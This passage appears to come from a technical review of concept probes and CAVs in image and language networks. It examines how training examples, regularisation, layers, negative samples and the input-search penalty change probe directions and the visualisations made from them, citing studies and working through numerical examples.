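If the activations were pure noise, sharing the negatives would produce a similarity of 0.5 even with no common feature. Real activations are not pure noise, so 0.5 isn't the right baseline, but the effect of sharing negatives makes the gap between 0.62 and 0.44 less impressive. The first probe also selects the false positives, which pulls the second direction towards the first. A second probe with fresh negatives would have been a better comparison.

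A probe's weights can depend heavily on its training images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained CAVs for the same 32 concepts on the same scene classifier, using two entirely different image collections. The CAVs detected their concepts well in both collections, but the mean cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was only about 0.08, so they were almost perpendicular on average. By comparison, a car probe and a car-free probe that share half their training images have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Perpendicular weights may still lead to similar pictures, because the gradient passes back through the network before it reaches the image.

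Some features of false positives are related to the concept. For example, the false positives for "dog" appear to share features of living animals. Other animals have fur too, but a dog probe that responds to fur is much less wrong than a car probe that responds to trees.

### Why a probe uses a feature it does not need

A probe for cars can rely partly on roads even if it could recognise every car without them. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this kind of reliance can occur in max-margin classifiers, which choose the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest training examples. They assume ideal conditions, in which the layer keeps the concept and the correlated feature in separate activations, and the concept's activations are enough to classify every example. Even then, the classifier gives the correlated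 feature some weight if that feature also separates the examples nearest the boundary.

For example, suppose the first activation measures "car" and the second "road", and the examples nearest the boundary are (1, 0.5) with a car and (−1, −0.5) without one. A probe with weights (1, 0) uses only the car activation, and both examples are a distance of 1 from its boundary. With weights proportional to (1, 0.5), they are farther away, at 1.25/√1.25, or about 1.12. Both probes classify everything correctly, including a large car away from any road at (3, −0.5). If each input feeds one activation directly, maximising the second probe adds half a unit of road for every unit of car.

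Under mild conditions, unpenalised logistic regression approaches the max-margin direction when a boundary separates the examples perfectly. The examples used to train the ResNet50 probes could be separated this way, so the result probably applies to those probes at least roughly.

Correlated features do not always harm a probe this much. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 training sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how strongly two of these were correlated. Probes on two small language models matched the true labels about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, and less well above that. The car probe was trained on 100 images, and nobody controlled how often cars appeared with roads in them.

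A probe learns what separates the positive examples from the negative ones, so the negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. If most of the images with cars show a road and few of the images without cars do, the probe learns roads as well as cars. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found that the choice of negative images could substantially change the meaning of a CAV in a skin-cancer classifier. They also point out that the label on a CAV comes from its examples, so a vector labelled "striped" may also encode "red".

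### What the pictures contain

To make a picture from a probe, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues start with a random image *x* and adjust it to maximise

$$\frac{f_l(x)\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|f_l(x)\|},$$

where *f*ₗ(*x*) is the list of activations at the chosen layer and **v** is the probe's direction. After each step they randomly rotate, rescale or crop the image, because the search otherwise tends to produce fine-grained noise.

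Dividing by the length of the activations changes the goal of the search from the highest probe output to activations that point in the same direction as the weights. In the earlier two-feature example, this would require the unrelated feature *n* to fall by half a unit for every unit of *c*, even with the perfect probe. ResNet50's activations at this layer cannot be negative, so the search can't exactly match a direction with negative weights, but changing unrelated features can still increase the objective.

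The ordinary probe for "car" produced an image with what look like patches of vegetation and road. The false-positive probe's image had similar features. For comparison, the group trained segmentation probes, which use the object outlines as well as the labels. A segmentation probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at each position in the layer's grid, and is trained to make the resulting map match the object's outline. The images from these probes had less water around the boats, less road around the cars, and less grass or hay around the horses.

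The network, layer and search were the same for both sets of pictures, so the difference in the amount of water must come from the probe. But the two probes also differ in other ways. The segmentation probe is much less accurate on ordinary photographs, and for "car" it seems to respond mostly to shiny metal, while the ordinary probe also responds to wheels.

The pictures are also evidence that the fitting method does not determine most of what they show. They were largely consistent across the types of probe the group tried, and many showed exaggerated but recognisable features of the right object. Pattern directions, which here are differences of means, usually gave pictures that the group could not tell apart from those of ordinary probes.

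A test on the network's output supports this more favourable view. The group checked whether a small step along the "dog" direction raises the network's predictions for each of its 1,000 classes. The step raised predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time with every type of probe, and for most other classes close to 50% of the time. The directions therefore capture something that affects how the network classifies dogs, even if they capture other things too.

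The agreement between the pictures is good evidence that the choice between an ordinary probe and a pattern direction made little visible difference. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the examples, because all the probes were trained on the same kind of photographs and could all have picked up the same roads. The ordinary and pattern directions were nearly identical with 10 training examples but differed with 50, even though the pictures still looked alike.

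As the training set grew from 10 examples to 1,000, the ordinary probe's pictures gained eyes and snouts for "dog" and lost some of the background for "car", while the pattern direction's pictures hardly changed. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging. If 99 of 100 car images contain a road, the one without a road barely changes the mean, but a classifier's boundary can shift to classify it correctly.

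A visualisation can also show only the intended concept when the probe responds to other features as well. Maps of the image regions each probe responds to showed that probes for "building" often respond to the upper corners, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. The other visualisations did not readily reveal this.

### Changing the background

The group also tested the probes without generating any pictures. They replaced the backgrounds in the test images with random images that did not contain the concept. A probe that depends on the usual background should then do badly. They also calculated a segmentation score, which is the share of a probe's positive evidence that falls inside the object's outline. Averages over five repeats, with 50 positive training images per concept, were:

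| Probe | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Pattern direction | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Average of ordinary and segmentation | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 |
| Ordinary, same weights at every position | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Segmentation, same weights at every position | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

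Chance is 0.5, so the ordinary probe fell from 33 percentage points above chance on the original images to 5 on the altered images. The segmentation probe fell from 13 to 9, so it did better than the ordinary probe on the altered images despite doing worse on the originals. Using the same weights at every position helped both probes, probably because a probe with fewer weights can fit fewer accidental correlations.

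The segmentation scores are more useful for comparing probes than for judging one alone. A score of 0.161 would be no better than chance for an object that fills 16% of the image. Each position in a late layer also depends on a large part of the image, so evidence at positions outside the object's outline may still come from the object.

Pasting an object onto a new background can also create unnatural edges, lighting and scale, which could cause the network to make errors even if the probe never used the background. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) separates the effect of pasting from the effect of losing the information in the background. The study cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original images correctly, 82.3% with a background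 from the same class, and 76.3% with a random one. Pasting alone therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and losing the information in the background lowered it by another 6.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did not include a same-class control, so some of the ordinary probe's 28-point drop may be unrelated to correlated backgrounds. We can't subtract 14 points from it, because Xiao's group measured the network's own classifications into nine broad classes, not the output of probes. The comparison between probes is more informative, since all of them were tested on the same kind of altered images. If pasting had simply destroyed the information in the layer, the segmentation probe could not have kept two-thirds of its advantage over chance while the ordinary probe lost most of its advantage. However, a probe for object textures may be less affected by pasted edges.

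### Subtracting the false-positive direction

If the false-positive probe captures the unwanted features, it may be possible to remove them by subtraction. For directions of length 1, the group calculated

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{v}_{\text{ord}}-(\mathbf{v}_{\text{fp}}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{ord}})\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{fp}},$$

where **v**ₒᵣd is the ordinary direction and **v**fp the false-positive one. The result is perpendicular to **v**fp. At the mean similarity of 0.62, the subtraction removes about 38% of the squared length. For "car", the vegetation and road became far less prominent in the picture, and the group reports clearer pictures for most concepts. The evidence is visual, as the published table of accuracies and segmentation scores does not include the subtracted directions.

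The subtraction removes only the road if the false-positive direction contains only the road. Suppose the ordinary direction is (0.8, 0.6), where the first coordinate is "car" and the second is "road". If the false-positive direction is (0, 1), the result is (0.8, 0), as intended. But false positives for "car" might include vans or buses, which share features with cars. If the false-positive direction is (0.6, 0.8), the result is (0.224, −0.168), which has a negative weight on "road". A search with this direction would remove roads from the image, and the picture would look cleaner because roads lower the new probe's score.

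Kumar and colleagues proved a related result for methods that remove a concept from a network's activations by deleting a probe's direction. If the probe also has weight on other features, deleting its direction mixes those features with the concept or damages them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues leave subtraction to future work, and note that this assumes subtraction works better than adding the false positives to the original probe's training set as negatives.

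### Making concept directions perpendicular

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust many concept directions at once. Their main data are the CelebA photographs of celebrities, which have labels for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often appear together in pictures of men, so their CAVs point in similar directions. The method starts from pattern directions and minimises

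$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\|CC^{\top}-I\|_F^2.$$

The first term keeps each direction close to what its own examples support. The second term is a penalty that grows as any pair of directions departs from perpendicular. The rows of *C* are the directions, so *CC*ᵀ is a table of their similarities. The setting α controls the balance between the two terms. Moderate values made the directions almost perfectly perpendicular and barely changed how well they detected their concepts on average, but very large values made detection much worse. Among individual concepts, detection improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young".

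The group then used the directions to edit faces. They encoded a photograph with a diffusion autoencoder, moved the code along a necktie direction and decoded the result. The original direction added a moustache and glasses as well as a necktie. The perpendicular direction added the necktie with fewer of these extra features. The group show example images but do not report how often each extra feature appeared or how much it changed.

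They did test the method for a different use, removing a feature that a classifier relies on by mistake. They added a timestamp to 40% of the images of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and often placed a white box in images with a timestamp. A classifier trained on these images used the timestamp as a shortcut. Removing the original timestamp direction reduced this problem slightly but substantially lowered accuracy on clean images, while removing the perpendicular direction did well on both measures. This supports using the method to edit activations, but it does not show that perpendicular directions give cleaner results when a search changes the input to maximise a probe.

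### When perpendicular directions are wrong

Two CAVs can be similar because their concepts occur together in the photographs, or because the layer stores the concepts in overlapping directions. Making the CAVs perpendicular has different effects in the two cases.

Let *b* be the amount of beard and *t* the amount of necktie, each with variance 1. First suppose that the layer stores them separately, with activations (*b*, *t*), but that their correlation in the photographs is 0.5. Their pattern directions are then (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Now suppose instead that the two amounts are uncorrelated in the photographs, but the layer stores beards along (1, 0.5) and neckties along (0.5, 1). The pattern directions are the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Rotating each by the same amount until they are perpendicular gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both cases.

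The table shows how much *b* changes for each unit of *t* when a researcher uses the necktie direction, either as a step in activation space or as the readout in an input search.

| Source of the similarity | Step, original | Step, perpendicular | Input search, original | Input search, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Layer | 0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If the photographs are the source, the repair works perfectly. If the layer is the source, the original direction was already right for an activation step, and the repaired one removes half a unit of beard for every unit of necktie. The repair still improves an input search in that case, but it doesn't eliminate the beard. The correlation between the labels would distinguish these two extremes. With real data, both sources tend to be present, because networks also learn from correlated examples.

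In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues show how correlated data can lead a network to store features in overlapping directions. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of which words appear in passages of text. When the networks had little space for the compressed version, or training penalised large weights, they gave related words overlapping directions. The overlap helps a network reconstruct "Christmas", because the presence of "December" is evidence for it. Forcing those two directions apart would erase a relation that the network uses.

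Some relations are also part of what the concepts mean. CelebA's attributes include "no beard" and "goatee", which should oppose each other, but the general penalty pushes them to be unrelated. Likewise, a direction for "dog" should increase "animal". Erogullari and colleagues let the user strengthen or relax the penalty for chosen pairs, which helps only if the user already knows which relations to keep.

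Perpendicular directions don't guarantee independent effects. Mueller and colleagues changed features in language models that looked well separated by standard measures, and a single change often affected several unrelated concepts. When they changed two features at once, the effects added up, so interactions between the features could not explain the extra changes. They conclude that researchers have to check the output before and after an intervention.

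### A fact about the model or a warning about the probe

Water in a picture made from a "boat" probe can be interpreted in two ways. Hammersborg and Strümke treat some unexpected changes as a discovery about how the network entangles concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, including Strümke, mostly treat background features as a sign that the probe has missed its target. The ResNet50 results favour the second interpretation for at least part of the background, since pictures from the same layer had less background when the group trained the probe with outlines.

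The network itself may also use water to recognise boats. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified 17.8% of images correctly from the background alone, compared with 11% for guessing, and its accuracy fell by 6 points when the background no longer matched the object. The network therefore uses backgrounds to some extent, and the probe may have exaggerated a real dependence on water.

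To help determine whether the water came from the training examples or from an entangled layer, a researcher could train a new boat probe with boats on land among the positives and empty water among the negatives. If the picture made with the new probe still contains water, an entangled layer becomes more plausible, although the search could also be responsible. If the water disappears, the layer allows a probe to detect boats without it, and the water in the first picture probably came from the training examples. The network might still use water to classify boats, but showing this would require evidence from its output.

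## How the fitting method, the penalty and the layer change the probe's direction

A probe's direction depends on more than its training examples. Two researchers can give the same photographs to the same network and get different directions because they used different fitting methods, penalised the probe's weights by different amounts or read different layers. The random numbers used during fitting can also change the direction. Any of these differences can change the input that maximises the probe's output, even though the network stays the same.

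### Comparing directions with edited images

A researcher needs a reference to judge which of two directions is better. Pahde and colleagues made one by adding concepts to images themselves. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one of five age groups. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, while the other parts varied at random.

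With a planted concept, the group could produce two versions of an image that differ only in that concept. They ran both versions through the network and subtracted one list of activations from the other to get the true concept direction for that image. A CAV's alignment score is its cosine similarity with this difference, averaged over the images.

Pattern directions scored higher than filter directions at all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, on all three datasets. The filters, which were fitted with support vector machines, were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Two other networks and three other kinds of filter showed the same trends. Rescaling the activations before fitting brought the filters closer to the true direction, but the patterns were still closer.

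The alignment score favours patterns by design, however. If **u**ᵢ is the true direction for image *i*, scaled to length 1, then a CAV **v** of length 1 scores

$$\frac1n\sum_i \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}_i=\mathbf{v}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{u}},$$

so the best possible CAV points along the average true direction. If images receive the concept at random, a pattern's difference of means estimates the average effect of adding the concept, which is almost the same thing. The high scores confirm that patterns estimate this effect well. They don't show that a pattern is the better readout for a search in the input, and the two-feature example suggests that it can be worse.

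In a second experiment, which does not depend on the score, the group fine-tuned each network to ignore the planted concept by penalising any change in the output from a small step along the CAV. When every test image had a timestamp, the original VGG16 classified 28% of them correctly. Fine-tuning with the four kinds of filter raised this to between 30% and 37%. Fine-tuning with the pattern raised it to 69%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82% to 80%. But for ResNet18 on the brightened X-rays, a logistic filter did better than the pattern, reaching 74% compared with 67%.

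These results may seem to conflict with the random-background test, where pattern probes did slightly worse than ordinary ones. They don't, because averages absorb whatever accompanies the concept. Suppose a car adds **s** to the activations and a road adds **r**. If 80% of the images with cars show a road and 30% of the other images do, the difference of means is

$$\mathbf{s}+(0.8-0.3)\,\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{s}+0.5\,\mathbf{r}.$$

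If **s** and **r** are perpendicular and equally long, this direction has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the true one, and adding more photographs with the same mix of roads would not improve it. For the cartoon birds, the unwanted term disappears because the other parts are equally common with and without the concept. In the car example, an unpenalised regression would give the road no weight, since the activation along **s** already predicts the label perfectly. Correlation in the photographs can therefore make a pattern less accurate than it looked on planted concepts, and mixing within the layer can pull a filter away from the true direction.

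### Why unpenalised regression favours quiet directions

Emneby and colleagues, whose birth-year probe read the year accurately but failed to change the model's answers, give a derivation that helps to explain the failure. They describe the activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated across the dataset. Because of this, the weight on each component can be worked out separately. Let *z*ⱼ be the position of example *j* along one component and *f*ⱼ the quantity that the probe should predict, both with their averages subtracted. Ridge regression chooses the weight *w* that minimises

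$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(w z_j-f_j)^2+\lambda w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by *n* gives

$$w=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(z,f)}{\operatorname{var}(z)+\lambda/n}.$$

Now take a component that has nothing to do with *f*. In a finite sample, its covariance with *f* will still not be exactly zero. The typical size is σ_z σ_f/√*n*, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of *z* and *f*. Without a penalty, dividing by the variance σ_z² gives a typical weight of

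$$\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_z\sqrt n},$$

which grows without limit as the component gets quieter. With 100 examples and σ_f = 1, an irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of about 0.1, while one with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a weight of about 10. A penalty keeps the denominator from falling below λ/*n*. With λ = 1, both weights come out at about 0.1, and still quieter components get even smaller weights.

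The group tested the argument on two networks. One was the language model Llama-2-7B, with 8,000 prompts about people's birth years. The other was a four-layer transformer trained to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states. The best predictor of that process has to track the probability of each state. The probes had to predict these probabilities, which can be calculated exactly, from the activations.

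For comparison, the group fitted directions by gradient descent so that edits along them changed the output correctly, without optimising for decoding accuracy. In the table, the intervention loss is the average squared difference between the output after an edit and the output the edit should have produced. Its units differ between the two networks.

| Network | Direction | Variance of activations along it | Angle to the direction trained on edits | Intervention loss |
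|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised probe | 0.021 | 84.7° | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 3.83 | 26.3° | 7.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | Trained on edits | 8.28 | 0° | 6.42 |
| Small transformer | Unpenalised probe | 0.00000001 | 89.8° | 0.214 |
| Small transformer | Ridge probe | 5.10 | 28.9° | 0.00195 |
| Small transformer | Trained on edits | 9.72 | 0° | 0.00188 |

Without any edit, the group got a loss of 13.7 for Llama-2-7B. The angle between the unpenalised probe and the direction that worked was 84.7°. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the probe had little in common with the working direction. The group also searched combinations of the 100 components with the largest unpenalised weights and found no direction that worked. The ridge probe gave little of its weight to the component with the highest variance, 25,570.

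Testing on held-out data would have revealed the problem in Llama-2-7B. When the group fitted the probes on 80% of the prompts, the unpenalised probe's error was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's was 0.27 and 0.28. For the small transformer, choosing the probe with the lower held-out error would have been a mistake. The unpenalised probe had a held-out error of 0.0004, about a tenth of the ridge probe's, but edits along its directions had almost no effect.

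Sampling noise can't be the whole explanation for the transformer, because the main experiment used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Its standard deviation is about a billionth, which may be little more than rounding error. Emneby's group does not explain why such a component covaries with the target. The formula shows only that an unpenalised probe magnifies the covariance, whatever its source.

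A penalty can also be too large, since increasing it turns the probe towards the pattern direction. In Llama-2-7B, the intervention loss first fell and then rose as λ grew, so a moderately penalised probe worked better than one close to the pattern. In the timestamp experiment, the pattern clearly worked better. The use of names might explain the difference, since a name may also be associated with a nationality or a profession whose frequency changes with birth year, and a pattern would include those associations too.

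Emneby's group tested regression probes on continuous quantities by editing activations. They made no pictures and tested no yes-or-no probes. They chose λ from about a dozen values using the intervention loss, so the results show that a good penalty exists, but a researcher who chooses the penalty for decoding accuracy might not find it.

### What the penalty does to a picture

Real probes are fitted to finite samples, so a penalty helps by limiting how much they magnify chance correlations. This doesn't contradict the two-feature example, in which the unpenalised probe gave the cleanest search in the input, because that example used exact covariances and so had no chance correlations to magnify.

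Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, each fed by a different input. Input *u*, the real signal, has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with the label. Input *e* is fine pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and in 100 examples its covariance with the label is 0.001 by chance. The unpenalised weights are 0.8 and 10, so the search's first step changes *e* 12.5 times as much as *u*. With a penalty of λ = 1, the weights are 0.79 and 0.099, and the first step changes *e* an eighth as much as *u*.

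A larger penalty therefore removes changes due to chance, but it can add changes to features that the layer mixes with the concept. More training examples reduce the chance changes without affecting the changes to mixed features, so the best penalty for a clean picture depends on both the layer and the size of the dataset.

Photographs contain little fine noise of the kind in the example, but a search over pixels can add much more. This could be one reason Hammersborg and Strümke found that faint noise raised their probe's output. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct ordinary images can't easily produce such noise, so a search in its code may hide the fault in the probe.

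The chess probe's L1 penalty sets a threshold for each weight. The probe's training data contain equal numbers of threatened and safe queens, so with all weights at zero the probe outputs ½, where the sigmoid's slope is ¼. A small weight on activation *z* then reduces the average squared error by

$$2\cdot\tfrac14\cdot|\operatorname{cov}(z,f)|=\tfrac12\,|\operatorname{cov}(z,f)|$$

per unit of weight, and costs λ = 0.01 per unit. The weight can leave zero only if the covariance exceeds 0.02. The label has a standard deviation of ½, so an activation with a standard deviation of 1 needs a correlation of more than 0.04 with the label.

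Chance correlations in 400,000 training positions are typically about 0.0016, so the penalty easily excludes them. But a real, weak correlation of 0.05 would pass, and any feature that is slightly more common when a queen is under threat could produce one. This calculation treats each activation alone. In the full probe, other activations may already supply the same information, and activations that vary less need a higher correlation to pass.

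An L1 penalty did not make the filters more useful in the timestamp experiment. The filter that used the direction from lasso, a linear regression with that penalty, raised VGG16's accuracy on the timestamped images by 2 percentage points, the smallest gain of the four filters.

Different directions can produce similar pictures. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) shows with simulated data that an ordinary classifier's direction can turn a long way while its loss stays low, so training only loosely constrains the direction. Walker proposes using a boundary vector, which is fitted to the differences between neighbouring examples on either side of the boundary. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Walker compared ordinary and boundary vectors pointing from "8" to "0". For each vector, he searched for the change to an image of an 8, limited to a fixed size, that moved the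 activations furthest along it. Both searches changed the centre of the image, where erasing the crossing strokes of an 8 leaves a 0. The two digits are easy to tell apart, so the agreement may not extend to concepts in cluttered photographs.

### Where the activations move during a search

In the two-feature example, a search in the input moved the activations along the probe's pattern direction instead of along its weights **w**. Doumanoglou and colleagues similarly model the activations of a layer with many concepts as a sum of encoding directions, each multiplied by the amount of its concept, plus distractors and a constant.

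If the input controls each of these amounts separately, a search with a correct probe again moves the activations along the encoding direction **s** of the intended concept. If the probe is slightly wrong, with **w** · **s** = 1 but **w** · **d** = 0.3 for a distractor **d**, the activations move along **s** + 0.3**d**. The departure from **s** therefore measures the probe's error, whereas the angle between **w** and **s** can be large even for a correct probe.

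A researcher could check this prediction by recording the activations at each step and comparing their displacement with **w** and with the probe's pattern direction, which estimates **s**. Some disagreement is likely even with a correct probe, because pixels do not control concepts separately. For example, the pixels that form a wheel may also change the network's response to roundness or to the colour black.

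### Random seeds and negative examples

A CAV is usually fitted to one set of positive images and one random set of negatives. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the CAV depends on which negatives are drawn. For each of 48 textures and patterns, they kept 60 positive images fixed, drew 30 sets of 60 random images as negatives, and fitted a CAV with each set. They repeated this at several layers of large image networks and compared support vector machines with directions based on means.

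The average cosine similarity between two CAVs for the same concept ranged from 0.22 to 0.45 for the support vector machines, depending on the network, and from 0.60 to 0.83 for the mean-based directions. The two methods had similar accuracy. At a late layer of ResNet50, both classified 98% of the test images correctly, but two support vector machines for the same concept had an average similarity of only 0.19.

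Only part of this variation comes from the negatives, because the group fitted the support vector machines with an algorithm that also uses random numbers. The mean-based figures are less impressive than they look, since sharing half the training images can by itself produce a similarity of about 0.5, as with the car and false-positive probes.

Averaging several CAVs makes the result more repeatable. If every pair of CAVs has a similarity of ρ, the averages of two separate groups of *N* have a similarity of

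$$\frac{N\rho}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

For ρ = 0.19 and *N* = 30, this is 0.88. But averaging can't remove a feature that all the CAVs share, such as the road that appears in most of the positive images for "car".

Schmalwasser and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty on probes for medical concepts in chest X-rays, where it made little difference to stability. The similarity between repeated fits was 0.50 with the penalty, 0.46 for support vector machines and 0.79 for mean-based directions. All three had an accuracy of 71% or 72%.

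The sample of negatives can also affect how a probe's weight is spread across the image. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for "striped" on a late layer of a ResNet and mapped each CAV's weight at every location in the image. Each set of negatives gave a different map, but the average over many CAVs was nearly uniform. A picture made from a single CAV could therefore have its clearest stripes in one corner only because of the negatives used to train it.

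In the skin-cancer classifier, the kind of negative changed what the CAVs meant. Nicolson's group first used random images as negatives, and the CAVs for medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept raised this to between 60% and 75%. But the CAVs for regular and irregular blood-vessel structures, which should be opposites, then became more similar to each other than to the CAVs for other concepts. The group suspects this happened because the two had the same negatives, and concludes that the CAVs don't represent the concepts in their labels.

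Negative examples can also make a direction point away from other concepts. In synthetic images of coloured shapes made by Nicolson's group, the CAV for red pointed partly away from green and blue. The group attributes this to the way the network represents mutually exclusive colours. But the choice of examples may be enough to explain it, since the positive images contained only red shapes and the negatives contained every colour.

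To see why, suppose that the network stores *k* equally common colours along perpendicular directions of equal length. The difference of means for red is then its own direction minus the average of all *k*. For two different colours, these differences have a cosine similarity of

$$-\frac{1}{k-1},$$

which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. The group did find weaker negative similarities in the version with six colours than in the one with three. Maximising such a probe for red could remove a blue shape elsewhere in the image, although the blue shape does not affect whether the image contains red.

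### The same concept at different layers

A probe's direction is a list of weights for one layer, so directions from two layers can't be compared by their angle. Nicolson's group compared the directions' effects instead. They added a CAV to the activations of an earlier layer, ran the network forward to a later one, and checked whether the result matched adding the later layer's CAV there. They call two CAVs consistent if the results match for every input.

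They prove that consistency is possible only if the calculation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step along the earlier CAV. Ordinary networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. For example, many layers replace negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 then raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −0.5 raises it by only 0.5, so no fixed step in the later layer can match both changes.

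In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the CAVs for "striped" were more consistent across layers than random directions, but even optimising the later layer's vector specifically for consistency left some error. These differences can affect conclusions about the network. A common test, TCAV, counts how often a small step along a CAV raises the output for a class. In about one in seven of 96 concept-class combinations in ResNet-50, at least a quarter of the layers gave a different result from the rest on whether the concept counts for or against the class. The probes for "striped" were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested, so their accuracy did not reveal the inconsistency.

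Nicolson's group also generated images by starting from random noise and changing it to maximise **v** · **a**, where **v** is a layer's CAV and **a** is the layer's activations. For "car", the earlier layers of ResNet-50 produced many square, box-like shapes and nothing recognisable as a car, while later layers produced whole sections of cars. The group takes this as evidence that the CAVs represent different components of the concept at different depths.

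This is plausible, since earlier layers tend to respond to simpler shapes, but both the layer and the probe changed between the pictures. Perfect probes would have given the same picture at every layer, so the boxes show that at least some of the probes fail to track the concept on the strange images the search creates. An early layer may lack the information to distinguish cars from boxes, or detecting boxes may have been enough to separate the probe's training photographs. Training another probe on the same layer, with boxes and box-shaped buildings among the negatives, would help decide between these explanations.

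## Why the search alters unrelated inputs in tables and images

The search has its own settings, which can cause it to alter unrelated inputs even when the network, layer and probe stay the same. The distance penalty determines how the search divides a change among the inputs. For images, the search usually also needs something to stop the result from turning into noise, and this can alter unrelated inputs too.

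### The cheapest way to raise a probe's output

Suppose the probe's output is a linear function of the inputs, at least near the starting point. Its gradient **g** gives how much the output rises for a unit increase in each input. To raise the output by Δ, the search needs a change **δ** with **g** · **δ** = Δ. Many changes satisfy this, and the search selects the one with the smallest distance penalty.

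If the penalty is the straight-line length of the change, called its L2 norm, the cheapest change is parallel to the gradient:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}=\frac{\Delta}{\|\mathbf{g}\|_2^2}\,\mathbf{g}.$$

For a change **δ** of fixed length, **g** · **δ** is largest when **δ** points in the same direction as the gradient **g**, because **g** · **δ** can never exceed ‖**g**‖₂‖**δ**‖₂ and equals it only in that case. Every input with a non-zero gradient therefore changes in proportion to its gradient.

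With an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute changes, each unit of change in input *i* adds the same amount to the penalty and raises the output by |*g*ᵢ|. The search therefore gets the largest increase for a given penalty by changing only the input with the largest gradient and leaving all the others as they were.

For example, suppose one concept input has a gradient of 1, and 784 unrelated inputs (the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image) each have a gradient of 0.1. The squared length of **g** is 1 + 784 × 0.01 = 8.84. To raise the output by 1 under an L2 penalty, the search changes the concept input by 0.113 and each unrelated input by 0.011. The unrelated inputs account for 7.84/8.84, or 89%, of the total squared change. They also produce 89% of the rise in the output, so the concept input moves only about a ninth as far as it would if it were the only input changed.

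With an L1 penalty, the search would change only the concept input here. But if a single unrelated input had a gradient of 1.1, the search would change only that input. The result would look just as clean, with one changed input, even though the concept input stayed the same.

The penalty also determines whether the search moves at all. In the tabular version of concept backpropagation, the L2 norm is not squared. After the search has moved a distance *t* along the gradient, the objective is

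$$\lambda_1\big(\Delta-\|\mathbf{g}\|_2\,t\big)+\lambda_2\,t$$

until the output reaches its target. Each unit of distance changes this by λ₂ − λ₁‖**g**‖₂, which is the same at every point along the way. If λ₁‖**g**‖₂ is larger than λ₂, the search goes all the way to the target, and if it is smaller, the search stays at the start. A squared penalty would allow a compromise, because each further step would cost more than the last. A sigmoid can also stop the search partway, since its slope falls as the output approaches 1.

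Under this rule, the search can change a group of weak inputs even when it would change none of them alone. With both λs equal to 1, it would not change any one of the 784 unrelated inputs by itself, because each has a gradient of size 0.1, which is less than 1. Together, their gradient has a length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, which is greater than 1, so the search would reach its target even if the concept input had no effect on the output.

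### Bedrooms per occupant

Hammersborg and Strümke used the unsquared penalty, with both weights set to 1, on a small network trained on California housing data. Each sample describes a group of homes by six features, and the network predicts the group's median house value. The concept is the average number of bedrooms per household divided by the average number of occupants. The search made these changes to five samples:

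| Sample | Income | House age | Rooms | Bedrooms | Population | Occupants | Share of squared change on unrelated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.009 | 0.000 | +8.999 | +1.560 | +0.121 | −0.223 | 97% |
| 2 | 0.000 | +0.003 | +5.067 | +0.811 | +0.126 | −1.216 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.000 | +0.057 | +1.797 | +1.803 | −0.567 | −5.696 | 9% |
| 4 | +0.013 | +0.003 | −0.003 | 0.000 | +0.003 | −0.798 | under 0.1% |
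| 5 | +1.125 | +0.011 | −0.007 | +0.001 | −0.061 | −17.494 | 0.4% |

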